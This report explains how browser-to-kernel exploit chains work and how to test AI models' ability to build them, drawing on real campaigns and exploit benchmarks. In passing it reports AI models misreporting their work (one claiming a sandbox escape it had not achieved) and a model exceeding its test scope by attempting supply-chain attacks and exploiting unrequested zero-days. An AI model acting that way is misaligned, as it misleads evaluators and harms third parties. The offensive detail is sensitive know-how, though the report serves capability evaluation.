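# Testing Whether AI Systems Can Build Full-Chain Exploits Against Browsers, Sandboxes and Kernels

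## How a full-chain exploit works

A full-chain exploit is an attack program that combines several software flaws to cross every protection between something the attacker controls, usually a web page or a message, and a stated end point such as the kernel, the core of the operating system. Intelligence services and companies that sell spyware to governments use these exploits to take over phones and computers whose owners only opened a link. Building one is hard because browsers and operating systems have barriers one behind another, and a flaw that breaks the first usually does nothing to the second. Until early 2026, public assessments of AI systems stopped short of this level of skill. AI developers and security researchers have since reported working chains made with AI. Judging those reports or designing a test of this ability requires knowing what each part of a chain does and where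 it stops.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its developers did not intend, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. A single flaw usually gives the attacker a primitive rather than control of the machine. A primitive is a reusable ability, such as reading or writing memory at an address the attacker chooses. Much of the skill in writing exploits is in turning a weak primitive, such as writing one wrong value in one awkward place, into a strong one.

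A mitigation, such as Chrome's MiraclePtr, is a defence that makes a bug harder to exploit without fixing it. In many browser bugs, the program uses a block of memory after releasing it, when an attacker may already have filled it with other data. MiraclePtr counts the references to each protected block. If the program releases a block while references remain, Chrome keeps the block from being reused and overwrites it with a fixed pattern, so using it later causes a crash instead of giving the attacker control. Esage (2026), a researcher who reported bugs in several parts of Chrome that year, listed no bypass of this basic guarantee and wrote that Chrome's mitigations had blocked some of her bugs despite her best efforts. A real vulnerability can therefore be useless to an attacker, which is one reason why the number of bugs found is a poor measure of how many exploits were built.

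A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the vendor has no fix for it, usually because the vendor does not know about it. Once a fix is public, it becomes an n-day. Attackers can still exploit it in every unpatched copy, and it is easier to find because anyone can compare the code before and after the fix.

### From a web page to the kernel

A modern browser consists of several programs, called processes, that run at the same time. In Chrome, the main browser process draws the user interface and supervises the others. Web pages run in renderer processes, which have very limited access to the rest of the machine. On desktop computers, Chrome gives each website its own renderer. Other processes handle graphics and network traffic. A malicious page starts in a renderer, the least trusted type of process, and at first it can only run JavaScript under the browser's rules, like any other page.

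The usual way to break those rules is through the JavaScript engine, the component that turns a page's code into machine instructions while the page runs. Chrome's engine is V8, and Safari's is JavaScriptCore. The V8 team reported that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60 percent of those vulnerabilities were in V8. The team illustrated the typical mistake with an invented function that replaces certain numbers in an array with words. The function first converts each entry to a number, and JavaScript lets a page supply its own code for that conversion. A hostile page supplies code that shrinks the array. The function does not recheck the array's length, so its next write lands past the end, in memory that now serves some other purpose.

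Real bugs are subtler, but many involve an assumption about the data that was true a moment earlier but no longer is. Writing the engine in a safer programming language would only partly help, because historically about half of the V8 bugs that people discovered and exploited were in its compilers. Those bugs are logic errors in the compiler, and the memory corruption happens in the machine code it produces.

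An attacker can usually use such a bug to read and write the engine's own heap, the region of memory that holds the page's JavaScript objects. Some years ago, that was nearly enough to take over the renderer. Some of those objects contained the address of a data buffer. By overwriting that address, the attacker could read and write anywhere in the process's memory, and then control which instructions the process ran.

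V8's engine sandbox blocks this route. It replaces raw addresses inside the heap with either offsets, which can only point within a reserved region of memory, or entry numbers in a table outside that region. An attacker who overwrites an offset can therefore reach only another spot in the same region. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1 percent or less. According to Chromium's *V8 Sandbox*, the design assumes that the attacker can already change any memory inside the region and can probably also read memory outside it, for instance through hardware side channels. The sandbox is meant to prevent writing outside the region. At this point the attacker fully controls the page's JavaScript objects but cannot yet run native code, meaning their own machine instructions.

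An attacker needs a second vulnerability to get further. The V8 team found that nearly all the early holes in the engine sandbox were simple, such as a missing bounds check on a number read from inside the region. Simple bugs are easier to prevent with ordinary tools, and the team hoped the sandbox would eventually become a firmer boundary than the engine. According to the slides for *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, a 2024 OffensiveCon talk by V8's security lead, a typical Chrome chain that starts in V8 now needs a V8 bug, a V8 sandbox bug and a Chrome sandbox bug.

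The second bug lets the attacker run native code in the renderer. This code can read whatever the renderer holds for that site, send the browser process messages that no legitimate page would send, and directly call the operating system functions that remain open to a renderer. It cannot open the user's files, start other programs or install anything, because it is still confined by the process sandbox, which is enforced by the operating system rather than the engine. Chrome builds this sandbox differently on each platform. On Windows, the renderer runs with reduced permissions inside a container meant for untrusted apps. On Linux, a filter rejects most requests to the kernel. macOS and Android have equivalents. An exploit stage that escapes the sandbox on one system will often not work on another.

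There are two main ways out of the sandbox. One is a flaw in a more privileged process that acts for the renderer. For example, a renderer that cannot open a file must rely on another process to open it, and a mistake in how that process handles requests can let the attacker take it over. The other is a flaw in the kernel, because even a tightly confined process makes some kernel calls. Esage's inventory of Chrome 148 lists the kernel as the way around two of the Linux barriers. Chrome's developers know about this risk, so they keep trimming the list of permitted calls. On Windows, they have completely blocked renderers from using a large part of the kernel that handles graphics and windows.

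An attacker who takes over the browser process has the same rights as the user, and can read documents, steal saved logins and install malware that survives a restart. On a desktop computer that is enough for most espionage, although the attacker still cannot reach the kernel, other users' accounts or settings that need an administrator. Taking over the browser process on a phone gives less access, because each app sits in its own sandbox and the messages an attacker wants belong to other apps. Phone chains therefore tend to go on to kernel privilege escalation, which gives the attacker control of the kernel and, with it, every app's data. iPhones have extra protections around the kernel's memory tables, which stop unsigned code from running even after an attacker can write to kernel memory.

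### Why chains differ in length

The number of stages varies from chain to chain and is not always the four or so that one stage per barrier would give. The number of bugs is a poor measure of how much an exploit achieves.

If a renderer can reach a flawed part of the kernel directly, a single kernel bug can take the attacker from a confined process to full control, without a flaw in the browser process. Some chains also need additional bugs that don't cross any boundary between processes. For example, recent iPhones use pointer authentication, which signs certain memory addresses and rejects altered ones. An attacker who can already corrupt memory in the renderer needs a separate bypass for this mitigation before running any code.

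Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone exploit kit with five full chains for iOS versions 13.0 to 17.2.1. It lists 23 parts: five exploits that gain memory access in the renderer, five bypasses of pointer authentication there, two escapes from the renderer's process sandbox, six exploits for kernel privilege escalation, and five bypasses of the protection around the kernel's memory tables. The two sandbox escapes cover only versions of iOS 16. On other versions the kernel exploit probably ran straight from the renderer, though Google described its analysis as unfinished. The kit's parts were interchangeable, and its loader picked a set to match the phone.

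Some chains begin with a message instead of a web page. In a zero-click attack, the attacker sends a message with an attachment, and the phone processes the attachment, perhaps to prepare a preview, without the victim doing anything. The first bug is in the code that decodes an image, a font or a document. Operation Triangulation, an iPhone campaign that Kaspersky uncovered in 2023, started with an iMessage attachment of this kind, and two of Coruna's exploits use vulnerabilities from that campaign. An attacker who can run JavaScript can measure memory and adjust the exploit as it runs, but a file decoder gives the attacker much less opportunity to do this.

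Some applications require a shorter chain. Many desktop programs embed a browser engine to draw their windows, and frameworks such as Electron, which packages Chromium, let developers turn off the process sandbox. Without the sandbox, native code in the renderer already has the user's full rights. An engine bug that gives an attacker only sandboxed code execution in Chrome may therefore give control of the user's operating-system account when exploited in a chat program. A claim to have "exploited Chromium" could refer to either result.

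### Operation ForumTroll

In mid-March 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed a wave of infections among people who had clicked a link in an email. The emails invited media outlets, universities, research centres, government bodies and banks in Russia to the Primakov Readings, a Russian foreign-policy forum. Opening the link in Chrome was enough to cause an infection. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* reconstructs the attack. A small script first checked that a real browser was visiting, presumably to avoid serving the exploit to an automated scanner. An encrypted exploit for the renderer followed, and then the escape from the process sandbox.

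The escape used a logic flaw rather than memory corruption. Windows has special constants that refer to whichever thread uses them (a thread is a sequence of instructions running within a program). Chrome's browser process passes references of this sort between processes. When the renderer sent it one of these constants, the browser process interpreted it as one of its own threads and returned a working reference to that thread. The attackers used that reference to run code in the browser process and install their malware. Chrome's developers had guarded against one of these constants but missed another. Firefox's code had a similar pattern, which its developers fixed soon after.

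The chain ended in the browser process, with the user's rights. Kaspersky describes no kernel exploit, and spyware of this type did not need one. The renderer exploit, about half of the chain, remains unknown. By the time analysts looked, the malicious site was redirecting visitors to the forum's real page, and Kaspersky said that capturing the exploit would have meant waiting for another wave of attacks while users were at risk. Google released its fix for the sandbox escape on 25 March 2025, and that alone disabled the whole attack. Every exploit in a chain has to work, so defenders can stop an attack by fixing one of them, and they often learn only about the one they fixed.

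Kaspersky first described the operator as a state-sponsored group. Months later it linked the group's tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware vendor and the successor to Hacking Team. It based the link on code that the exploit and its loader share with Dante, a Memento product, but it did not see Dante itself in the ForumTroll attack. *Memento Labs’ alleged spyware use in Belarus and Russia* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reported that the company's chief executive confirmed that one of its government customers had been caught using its malware.

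### DarkSword

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) is the best public description of a complete exploit chain for a phone. DarkSword attacked iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7 through a web page in Safari. It used six vulnerabilities, but only five on any one phone, because two were alternatives for different iOS versions.

| Position of the attacker | Class of bug | What it gave | Zero-day when used? |
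|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Memory corruption in the JavaScript engine (two alternatives) | Reading and writing memory in the renderer | One yes, one no |
| Renderer | Bypass of pointer authentication | Code of the attacker's choice in the renderer | Yes |
| Renderer | Out-of-bounds memory access in a graphics library | Code in the graphics process | Yes |
| Graphics process | Memory-management flaw in the kernel | Control of a media-playback service with wider permissions | No |
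| Media-playback service | Race condition in the kernel's file-system layer | Reading and writing kernel memory | No |

Two of these bugs are in the kernel, but only the last gives the attacker control of it. The other moves the attacker from one process into a better-placed one. Stages should therefore be classified here by the boundary they cross rather than by the component that contains the bug. Three of the six vulnerabilities were not zero-days, so the developers evidently used new bugs where they needed them and older ones where those still worked.

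DarkSword ran entirely as JavaScript, even after it had left the browser, so it never had to load unsigned code. It therefore did not need to bypass the kernel's memory-table protections, whereas Coruna carried five separate exploits for that purpose.

Google found several groups using the same exploit chain. PARS Defense, a Turkish commercial surveillance vendor, used it in Turkey in November 2025, and another of its customers used it in Malaysia two months later. A group that Google could not identify targeted people in Saudi Arabia with a fake Snapchat page, and suspected Russian spies planted the chain on Ukrainian websites. Google reported the bugs to Apple in late 2025, and Apple finished fixing them in iOS 26.3. Google's analysts thought the individual stages were sophisticated but the code that loaded them was rather basic. The version used in Saudi Arabia sent some phones the exploit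 for the wrong iOS release, so the chain could fail on those phones even though its stages were well made.

### BlueMoon

The newest well-documented case dates from late summer 2026. *Once in a BlueMoon* (2026), by the email-security company Proofpoint, describes an exploit kit that combined two vulnerabilities in V8 with one in Windows. The first V8 bug was a type confusion, in which the engine treats one kind of object as another, and it gave the attacker memory access inside the engine sandbox. The second broke out of the engine sandbox and allowed native code to run in the renderer. The Windows bug was a memory overflow in the kernel's mechanism for passing messages between processes. According to TechRadar's *Multiple hacking groups found using the same Chrome malware*, it let code inside the low-privilege container both escape and gain SYSTEM rights, the highest ordinary level on Windows.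 The kit neither had nor needed a bug in Chrome's browser process. After exploiting the kernel flaw, it put its code in that process and from there ran whatever command the operators had set.

The Windows part of the chain worked only on older releases, including some versions of Windows 10 and the first release of Windows 11, so the full chain worked on fewer machines than the browser part alone would have.

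Proofpoint first saw BlueMoon on 28 August 2026, when a China-aligned espionage group used it against American non-profits, mining companies and commodity traders. Within days, three more groups were using it against American aerospace firms, a Vietnamese manufacturer and organisations in Indonesia and Singapore. Volexity, another security company, worked with Proofpoint on the investigation and published its own reports. *Mind the (Patch) Gap, Part 2* (Faris, 2026) adds a Chinese group that lured victims to fake websites on 3 and 4 September. The two companies name groups differently, so their counts cannot be added together.

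Such speed was odd for an expensive kind of tool, and Chromium's public source code probably explains it. Xakep's *Сразу четыре хак-группы пользуются эксплоит-китом BlueMoon* (2026) reports that the fix for the first V8 bug entered the public code on 7 August and reached the stable browser on 3 September. The first known attack came three weeks after the fix became visible and six days before users received it. The bug was therefore still a zero-day for Chrome users, although it was already an n-day for anyone reading the source. Proofpoint thought the kit's developer had probably worked from the public fixes for both V8 bugs. If so, the browser half of BlueMoon is evidence of skill at exploiting bugs and chaining them, but hardly any evidence of skill at finding them. A test that did not distinguish these skills would give the kit's author too high a score.

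Proofpoint's researchers also thought AI agents might have sped up the work, because the code contained notes on rounds of debugging and mentioned a file for carrying context between sessions. These traces suggest that someone used a coding assistant, but they don't show how much of the exploit it wrote.

By the last quarter of 2026, there was firmer evidence of AI contributing to this work. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a three-bug Chrome chain that AI agents and researchers at the security company XBOW built together, earning a $250,000 reward from Google. The researchers chose the targets and decided which parts to join. The chain ended in an unsandboxed Chrome process and did not reach the kernel.

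## Stating exactly which capability is being tested

Exploit writers traditionally prove that their code works by making it open the target machine's calculator. In 2026, researchers at two security companies used AI to build three exploits that opened a calculator from Chrome or from Chrome's engine inside another program. They called all three full chains, but only XBOW's had to break through Chrome's process sandbox. One of the others ran with that sandbox switched off, and the third probably did too.

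Readers can learn very little about what an AI system achieved from the phrase "full chain" alone. Test designers have to specify in advance the end point and the conditions under which the model must reach it.

### A ladder of end points

Five end points, ordered from shallowest to deepest, cover most claims about browser and phone exploits. The last column lists evidence that a tester could demand.

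| End point | What the attacker gains | Possible proof |
|---|---|---|
| Control inside the engine sandbox | Reading and changing the page's JavaScript objects at will | Reading and writing random values at places the tester picks |
| Native code in the renderer | Running machine instructions in a confined process | Running a small program whose output the tester can check |
| Code outside the process sandbox | On a desktop, everything the user can do | Reading a secret from a file that a confined renderer cannot open |
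| Kernel control | Power over every process and every app's data | Changing a value in kernel memory |
| Repeatable compromise of an unmodified device | Kernel control from one page or message, time after time, on a device with its normal settings | Repeating the kernel proof on several fresh devices |

*ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark built on 41 V8 bugs, divides the bottom of this ladder much more finely. Its 16 flags start with reaching the faulty code and crashing the engine, and end with running arbitrary code. A crash alone does not reach even the lowest end point in the table. The benchmark's checker sets random challenges, so a model cannot pass by printing the expected answer.

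An exploit can skip end points, as BlueMoon did when it went from the renderer straight to the Windows kernel. Testers should therefore record the furthest point each exploit reached.

Some exploits get out of the renderer without fully escaping the sandbox. *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a chain that the security company Calif built with AI help, running from the renderer to Chrome's GPU process, which handles graphics. On Windows, the GPU process has more privileges than a renderer but is still restricted. An earlier edition of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered up to $55,000 for running code in a renderer, $85,000 in the GPU or network process, and $250,000 in a process with no sandbox. Android does not sandbox the GPU process, so the same rules treated running code there as a full sandbox escape. A claim therefore has to name both the process and the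 operating system.

Repeatable compromise differs in kind from the other four achievements because the exploit must work reliably as well as reach a certain depth. ForumTroll infected real desktops without any known kernel exploit, so an attack can be reliable well short of the deepest level. Testers should report a success rate for whatever level the exploit reached.

The ladder measures how deep an attacker gets, which is only loosely related to how much harm the attack does. Security Boulevard (2026) describes a Safari flaw, found with the help of GPT-5.4, that could leak a visitor's data from other websites to a malicious page. An attacker who wants that data may not need to compromise the kernel. Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog* describes using Claude to exploit a browser that the analytics company PostHog ran on its servers with the process sandbox off. Running native code in that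 renderer was enough to expose the company's database credentials.

### Four claims on the ladder

The security company Hacktron published two of the exploits that opened a calculator. Its post *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes an attack on the old copy of Chrome's engine inside the chat program Discord. The post counts two bugs as a full chain for Discord, whose main window has no process sandbox, and three for apps that have one. Two is a fair count for Discord, since code in that window has the user's rights, but Claude never had to escape a process sandbox. The documented test used a copy of Chrome 138 with the sandbox switched off. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

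Three months later, Pedhapati reported in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its Ultra configuration, had written an exploit for a much newer Chrome. He called it both a "full renderer exploit" and a "full Chrome chain". He gave the model a "sandbox-enabled" build of V8's command-line shell, but that term refers to the engine sandbox, and he does not say whether the browser's process sandbox was on. It was probably off, because none of the steps he lists escapes it, yet the last one starts Calculator directly from the renderer, which a confined renderer could not do.

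| Exploit | Makers' description | Process sandbox | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord, April 2026 (Hacktron) | "Full chain" | Absent in Discord, off in the test browser | Native code in the renderer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, July 2026 (Pedhapati) | "Full renderer exploit" and "full Chrome chain" | Not stated, probably off | Native code in the renderer |
| Renderer to GPU process, finished June 2026 (Calif) | "Full chain" | Left the renderer for another restricted process | Between native code in the renderer and code outside the process sandbox |
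| XBOW, August 2026 (Dolan-Gavitt) | "Full chain" | On, and escaped | Code outside the process sandbox |

XBOW's exploit reached further than Calif's with three bugs against five. None of the four reached the kernel.

The word "sandbox" is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of the model for security work, had helped find two V8 vulnerabilities that could be combined to "escape the V8 heap sandbox", meaning the engine sandbox. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reported that the bugs could "escape the browser's sandbox". Most readers would take that to mean the process sandbox, which is a more advanced capability than the one OpenAI described.

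### Why browser vendors and phone attackers count differently

For a browser maker, an attack is complete once it escapes the browser. When Google (2023) offered extra rewards for full chains against Chrome, it required an escape from the browser sandbox. The attacker also had to be remote and run code outside the sandbox, according to Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023). The barriers beyond the sandbox belong mostly to the operating system, and Chrome's developers can do little about them.

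A spyware operator attacking a phone usually has to reach the kernel as well, because the messages and photos they want are in other apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group called DarkSword a "full-chain exploit" because it fully compromised iPhones.

Google's bounty programme uses "full-chain" even more broadly, for three different end points, each of which makes sense for its product. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M exploits* reports a reward of up to $250,000 for a "full-chain" exploit of Chrome's browser process, and up to $1.5 million for a "full-chain" compromise of a Pixel phone that reaches its separate security chip and persists. Without persistence, the maximum for the Pixel compromise is half as much.

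The definition of a full exploit can also depend on whose bugs the attacker used. In a 2012 contest, the Chromium Blog (2012) used "Full Chrome exploit" only for attacks that relied solely on bugs in Chrome itself, and "partial" for attacks that combined a browser bug with a Windows bug. By that rule, BlueMoon would be a partial exploit, even though it gave its users more control over the machine than XBOW's chain would.

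The starting point can be just as unclear. Forkast, a news site, used "full chain" for a Windows kernel exploit that attackers could use from inside the renderer sandboxes of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. That chain starts with code already running on the machine, so it needs no browser bug. Chrome's security advisories state the starting point more clearly. One that Rapid7 (2026) reproduces describes a sandbox escape by an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process". A test report can name its starting point in the same way.

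### The conditions of the test

Reaching the same end point can take very different amounts of skill, so a report should state seven conditions with each result: where the bugs came from, whether the model had source code, which version of the target it attacked, which mitigations were on, how much people helped, how many attempts the model made and how much it could spend.

The source of the bugs matters most, because finding a bug and exploiting one are separate skills. Testers can give the model a known bug, point it to a list of public fixes, or give it nothing. Pedhapati told Sol Ultra to look through V8's security fixes, so the model had to choose promising bugs but not discover any. In the Discord project, the researcher eventually chose the bug himself, after Claude had spent many sessions on poor candidates. Calif and XBOW worked with newly found bugs.

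These cases can be hard to tell apart. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to run code outside a sandboxed runtime, a confined environment for running programs. The model searched the runtime's public source code and found a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the bug, and the model built an exploit for it. Recognising the fix took skill, but the model did not discover an unknown flaw. Testers who want to measure discovery have to block access to new fixes or check afterwards whether the model used one.

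Giving the AI system source code is realistic for attacks on Chrome, since anyone can download that code. For a Windows kernel stage it would be a large and unrealistic advantage, because most outsiders have only the compiled program. Test designers may therefore need to decide separately for each stage of a chain whether to provide source code.

The version should be an exact build number with its release date. Discord's engine was nine major versions behind, so calling both it and the signed Chrome Beta that XBOW attacked "Chrome" hides a big difference. Even small differences can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 got Jaiswal's exploit working on his own test machine but stalled on PostHog's servers, where one memory offset was different. He needed a newer model, Opus 4.8, and a lot of back-and-forth to finish.

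A list of mitigations should cover at least the process sandbox, the engine sandbox, MiraclePtr and Chrome's hardened memory allocator, PartitionAlloc. Esage also had to deal with more general defences, such as address randomisation and limits on where a program may jump. The report should specify whether the exploit ran in the browser or only in V8's command-line shell, which offers test functions that web pages do not have. Calif's researchers left Claude to move their exploit from the shell to Chrome, and Claude failed until they gave it a four-word hint.

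That hint shows why hours of human help are an incomplete measure. The Discord exploit took about 20 hours of a researcher's time, much of it spent stopping sessions that were making no progress, but an expert can supply the missing idea in a few words. Jaiswal's scorecard for several models is a better format because it marks each step as autonomous, completed with a hint, or blocked. He also had to check the models' claims, since DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly reported a sandbox escape it had not achieved.

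These distinctions explain why the XBOW and Sol Ultra exploits don't contradict OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, which found that Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. XBOW used Sol to build its Chrome chain, but its researchers picked the targets, challenged the agents' results and redirected their searches. Sol Ultra worked with much less help, but it started from published fixes and probably faced no process sandbox.

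"Number of attempts" can refer to how many times the model tried to build an exploit or to how often the finished exploit works. Claude went through 27 failed approaches in 22 sessions before the Discord exploit worked, and a report that mentioned only the success would make the model look far more dependable than it was. For finished exploits, SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports a success rate of 70 to 80 percent for a 2025 sandbox escape. Calif's chain reached nearly 100 percent, but only after a couple more weeks of intermittent tuning.

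The budget should include time, model charges and human labour. Sol Ultra's exploit cost $1,596.89 over three days and the Discord exploit $2,283 over a week, while XBOW estimated about $40,000 in model charges for its six-day project. None of these figures includes wages, and XBOW's estimate also covers reaching a deeper end point and searching for new bugs. The harness should be described alongside the budget because it affects how the model uses that budget. Sol Ultra started 74 sub-agents, which did roughly 70 percent of the work.

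An invented result, written out in full, could read:

> Model M built an exploit that needed only one visit to a web page to run code in Chrome's browser process, outside the process sandbox and with the user's rights. It did not reach the kernel. The target was the stable release of Chrome on a fully updated Windows 11 laptop, with default settings and every mitigation on; the appendix gives both build numbers. The testers supplied three vulnerabilities that Google did not fix until after the test, with a short description of each. The model had Chrome's source code, compiled Windows files and a harness that let it start sub-agents, but no internet access or hints. It succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, each limited to 72 hours and $5,000 in model charges. The testers then ran each exploit 50 times on freshly installed machines, and the four worked 31, 38, 44 and 46 times. A run counted as a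 success only if the exploit read a random secret from a file that a confined renderer cannot open.

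## What public benchmarks measure and where they stop

Four public benchmarks test AI agents on known bugs in browser engines or operating system kernels, and each gives the agent one bug at a time. In the tasks that go furthest, the agent has to run native code in a JavaScript engine, or take control of a kernel from a program already running on the machine. A model could therefore score perfectly on all four without taking over a computer from a web page. By September 2026, one model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the hardest of the four for browser engines.

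### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can exploit n-days. For each of its 41 V8 bugs, the model receives a short description, the developers' fix, V8's source code and ready-made builds with debugging tools. The fix shows where the mistake was, so the model doesn't need to find the bug itself. The engine sandbox, address randomisation and the other defences of a normal release build stay on.

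Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one tool call. The researchers limited turns because a spending or time limit would penalise models that cost more per word or run on slow servers.

The benchmark sorts its 16 abilities into five tiers. For each tier, the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each of three models showed at least one ability from that tier during the standard runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were publicly available at the time, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was not.

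| Tier | What the model must show | Abilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Running the code that the fix changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Making the vulnerable build fail where the fixed build does not | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Controlled access to objects and memory inside the engine sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | Leaking addresses, or reading and writing memory, outside the engine sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
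| 1 | Redirecting the program to a chosen address, or running native code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

All 18 of Mythos Preview's successes in the top tier included native code. GPT-5.5's single success was a redirection without it.

Grading is automated, with no human or AI judge. The grader compares how the vulnerable and fixed builds behave for the lower tiers and uses random challenges for the higher ones. To prove native code execution, an exploit must make an operating system call that JavaScript on V8's main thread can't make. An ability counts only if it works in three rounds with a reshuffled memory layout, so an unreliable exploit gets no credit. However, abilities add up over a whole attempt, and a model can demonstrate them with separate programs, so a score of ten out of 16 doesn't mean that ten steps worked together.

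The press figures differ from those in the table. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 abilities out of 16 and reached the top tier on 21 bugs, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached it on two. Anthropic's researchers ran the Claude models. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the 21 combines the standard runs, in which Mythos Preview ran native code on 18 bugs, with a second set that included "nudges", in which it did so on 16.

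The harness sent these nudges automatically, although Infosecurity Magazine called them human hints. They were instructions to submit what the model had, start wrapping up, or carry on if it had stopped early. They made little difference to Mythos Preview, which averaged 9.55 without them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. They raised the number of bugs in the third tier from 13 to 22 for GPT-5.5 but halved it for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 ran native code only when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The paper lists one bug for it, while the public leaderboard lists two.

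In May 2026, publicly available models stopped at the engine sandbox. The turn limit doesn't seem to explain this, because failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. The type of bug mattered more. Public models did best on bugs in WebAssembly, a compact program format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, and made almost no progress on bugs in V8's compilers. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds. For one bug, it carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, the paper's first author, had once discussed with another exploit writer and dismissed as too complex.

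Four months later, the benchmark was nearly saturated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent, according to the security vendor Penligent. These scores aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 9.90 out of 16, or 62 percent, because the scoring differs. The leaderboard averages over separate attempts, as the research group Epoch AI explains in its notes on the benchmark. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI pooled everything that Astra managed in five attempts at each bug, which can only raise a score.

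OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the bugs, or exploits for them, during training. It therefore built a private version from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may well explain some of the drop from 100, but OpenAI describes the results on the newer set as rates of running native code, which is a much stricter measure than a pooled count of 16 abilities. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much Astra remembered. While working on the newer bugs, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, which the test didn't require.

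ExploitBench ends at native code in V8's command-line shell. Cheng and colleagues compare this to taking over one browser tab, which corresponds to the second of the ladder's five end points, native code in the renderer. The shell has no process sandbox around it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can escape one. It also leaves out two things a real attacker needs, a useful payload and an exploit that still works when the target's exact version is uncertain.

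### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger benchmark, with 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as video decoders, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but by default it does not get the fix.

To succeed, the agent has to retrieve a secret that only code with unauthorised privileges can read. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the assigned bug. When human experts labelled 58 attempts, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all of their labels and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56.

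The main results come from a single two-hour attempt at each task with the standard defences off. Wang and colleagues then retested each model on the tasks it had solved, this time with the defences on. For V8, those defences were address randomisation and the engine sandbox.

| Model and defences | Ordinary programs (of 520) | V8 (of 185) | Linux kernel (of 193) | Total (of 898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
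| Mythos Preview, off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Mythos Preview, on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

Turning the defences on eliminated 71 percent of Mythos Preview's successes and over 80 percent of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.4's successes fell from 54 to three, and the four weaker models had none. The figures with defences on are minimums, because tasks a model had failed without defences were not tested with them, but a model that can't exploit a bug in an undefended program will seldom manage it in a defended one. The successes mostly relied on already published techniques, including attacks on known weak points in the engine sandbox.

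The ranking also depends on the target. Mythos Preview was far ahead on V8, while GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks and still solved more of them with the defences on. A chain from a browser to the kernel needs both skills.

Mythos Preview did better on V8 bugs in ExploitBench than in ExploitGym, at least partly because the conditions differ. It ran native code on 18 of 41 bugs in ExploitBench with the engine sandbox on, and succeeded on 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. ExploitBench supplies the fix and counts the best of three attempts. Some of ExploitGym's V8 bugs came from automated testing tools, which often find crashes that no attacker could use, and the models did better on bugs that people had reported. Nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 898 bugs are exploitable, so a perfect score may be impossible.

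The two-hour limit also held back the strongest model, Mythos Preview, which was still solving more tasks at six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes. Scores also depend on a model's willingness to attempt an exploit. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, largely because it often decided early that a bug was not exploitable, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

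Newer models have scored well above these results. Noze reports 42.4 percent for Astra on ExploitGym, compared with 17 percent for Mythos Preview in the original two-hour runs, though the time limits and defences may have differed. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

ExploitGym's V8 tasks end where ExploitBench does, with native code running in the engine's shell. Its kernel tasks end at kernel control, the fourth end point on the ladder, and include escaping something like a process sandbox. The agent's program starts inside a restricted Linux environment and must compromise the kernel to read the disk that holds the secret. This resembles the last step of BlueMoon, but the agent can run native code on the machine from the start, and the restrictions differ from those Chrome places on a renderer. A model that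 solves a V8 task and a kernel task has built something like the first and last steps of a chain, but for unrelated software versions on separate machines.

### KEX-bench

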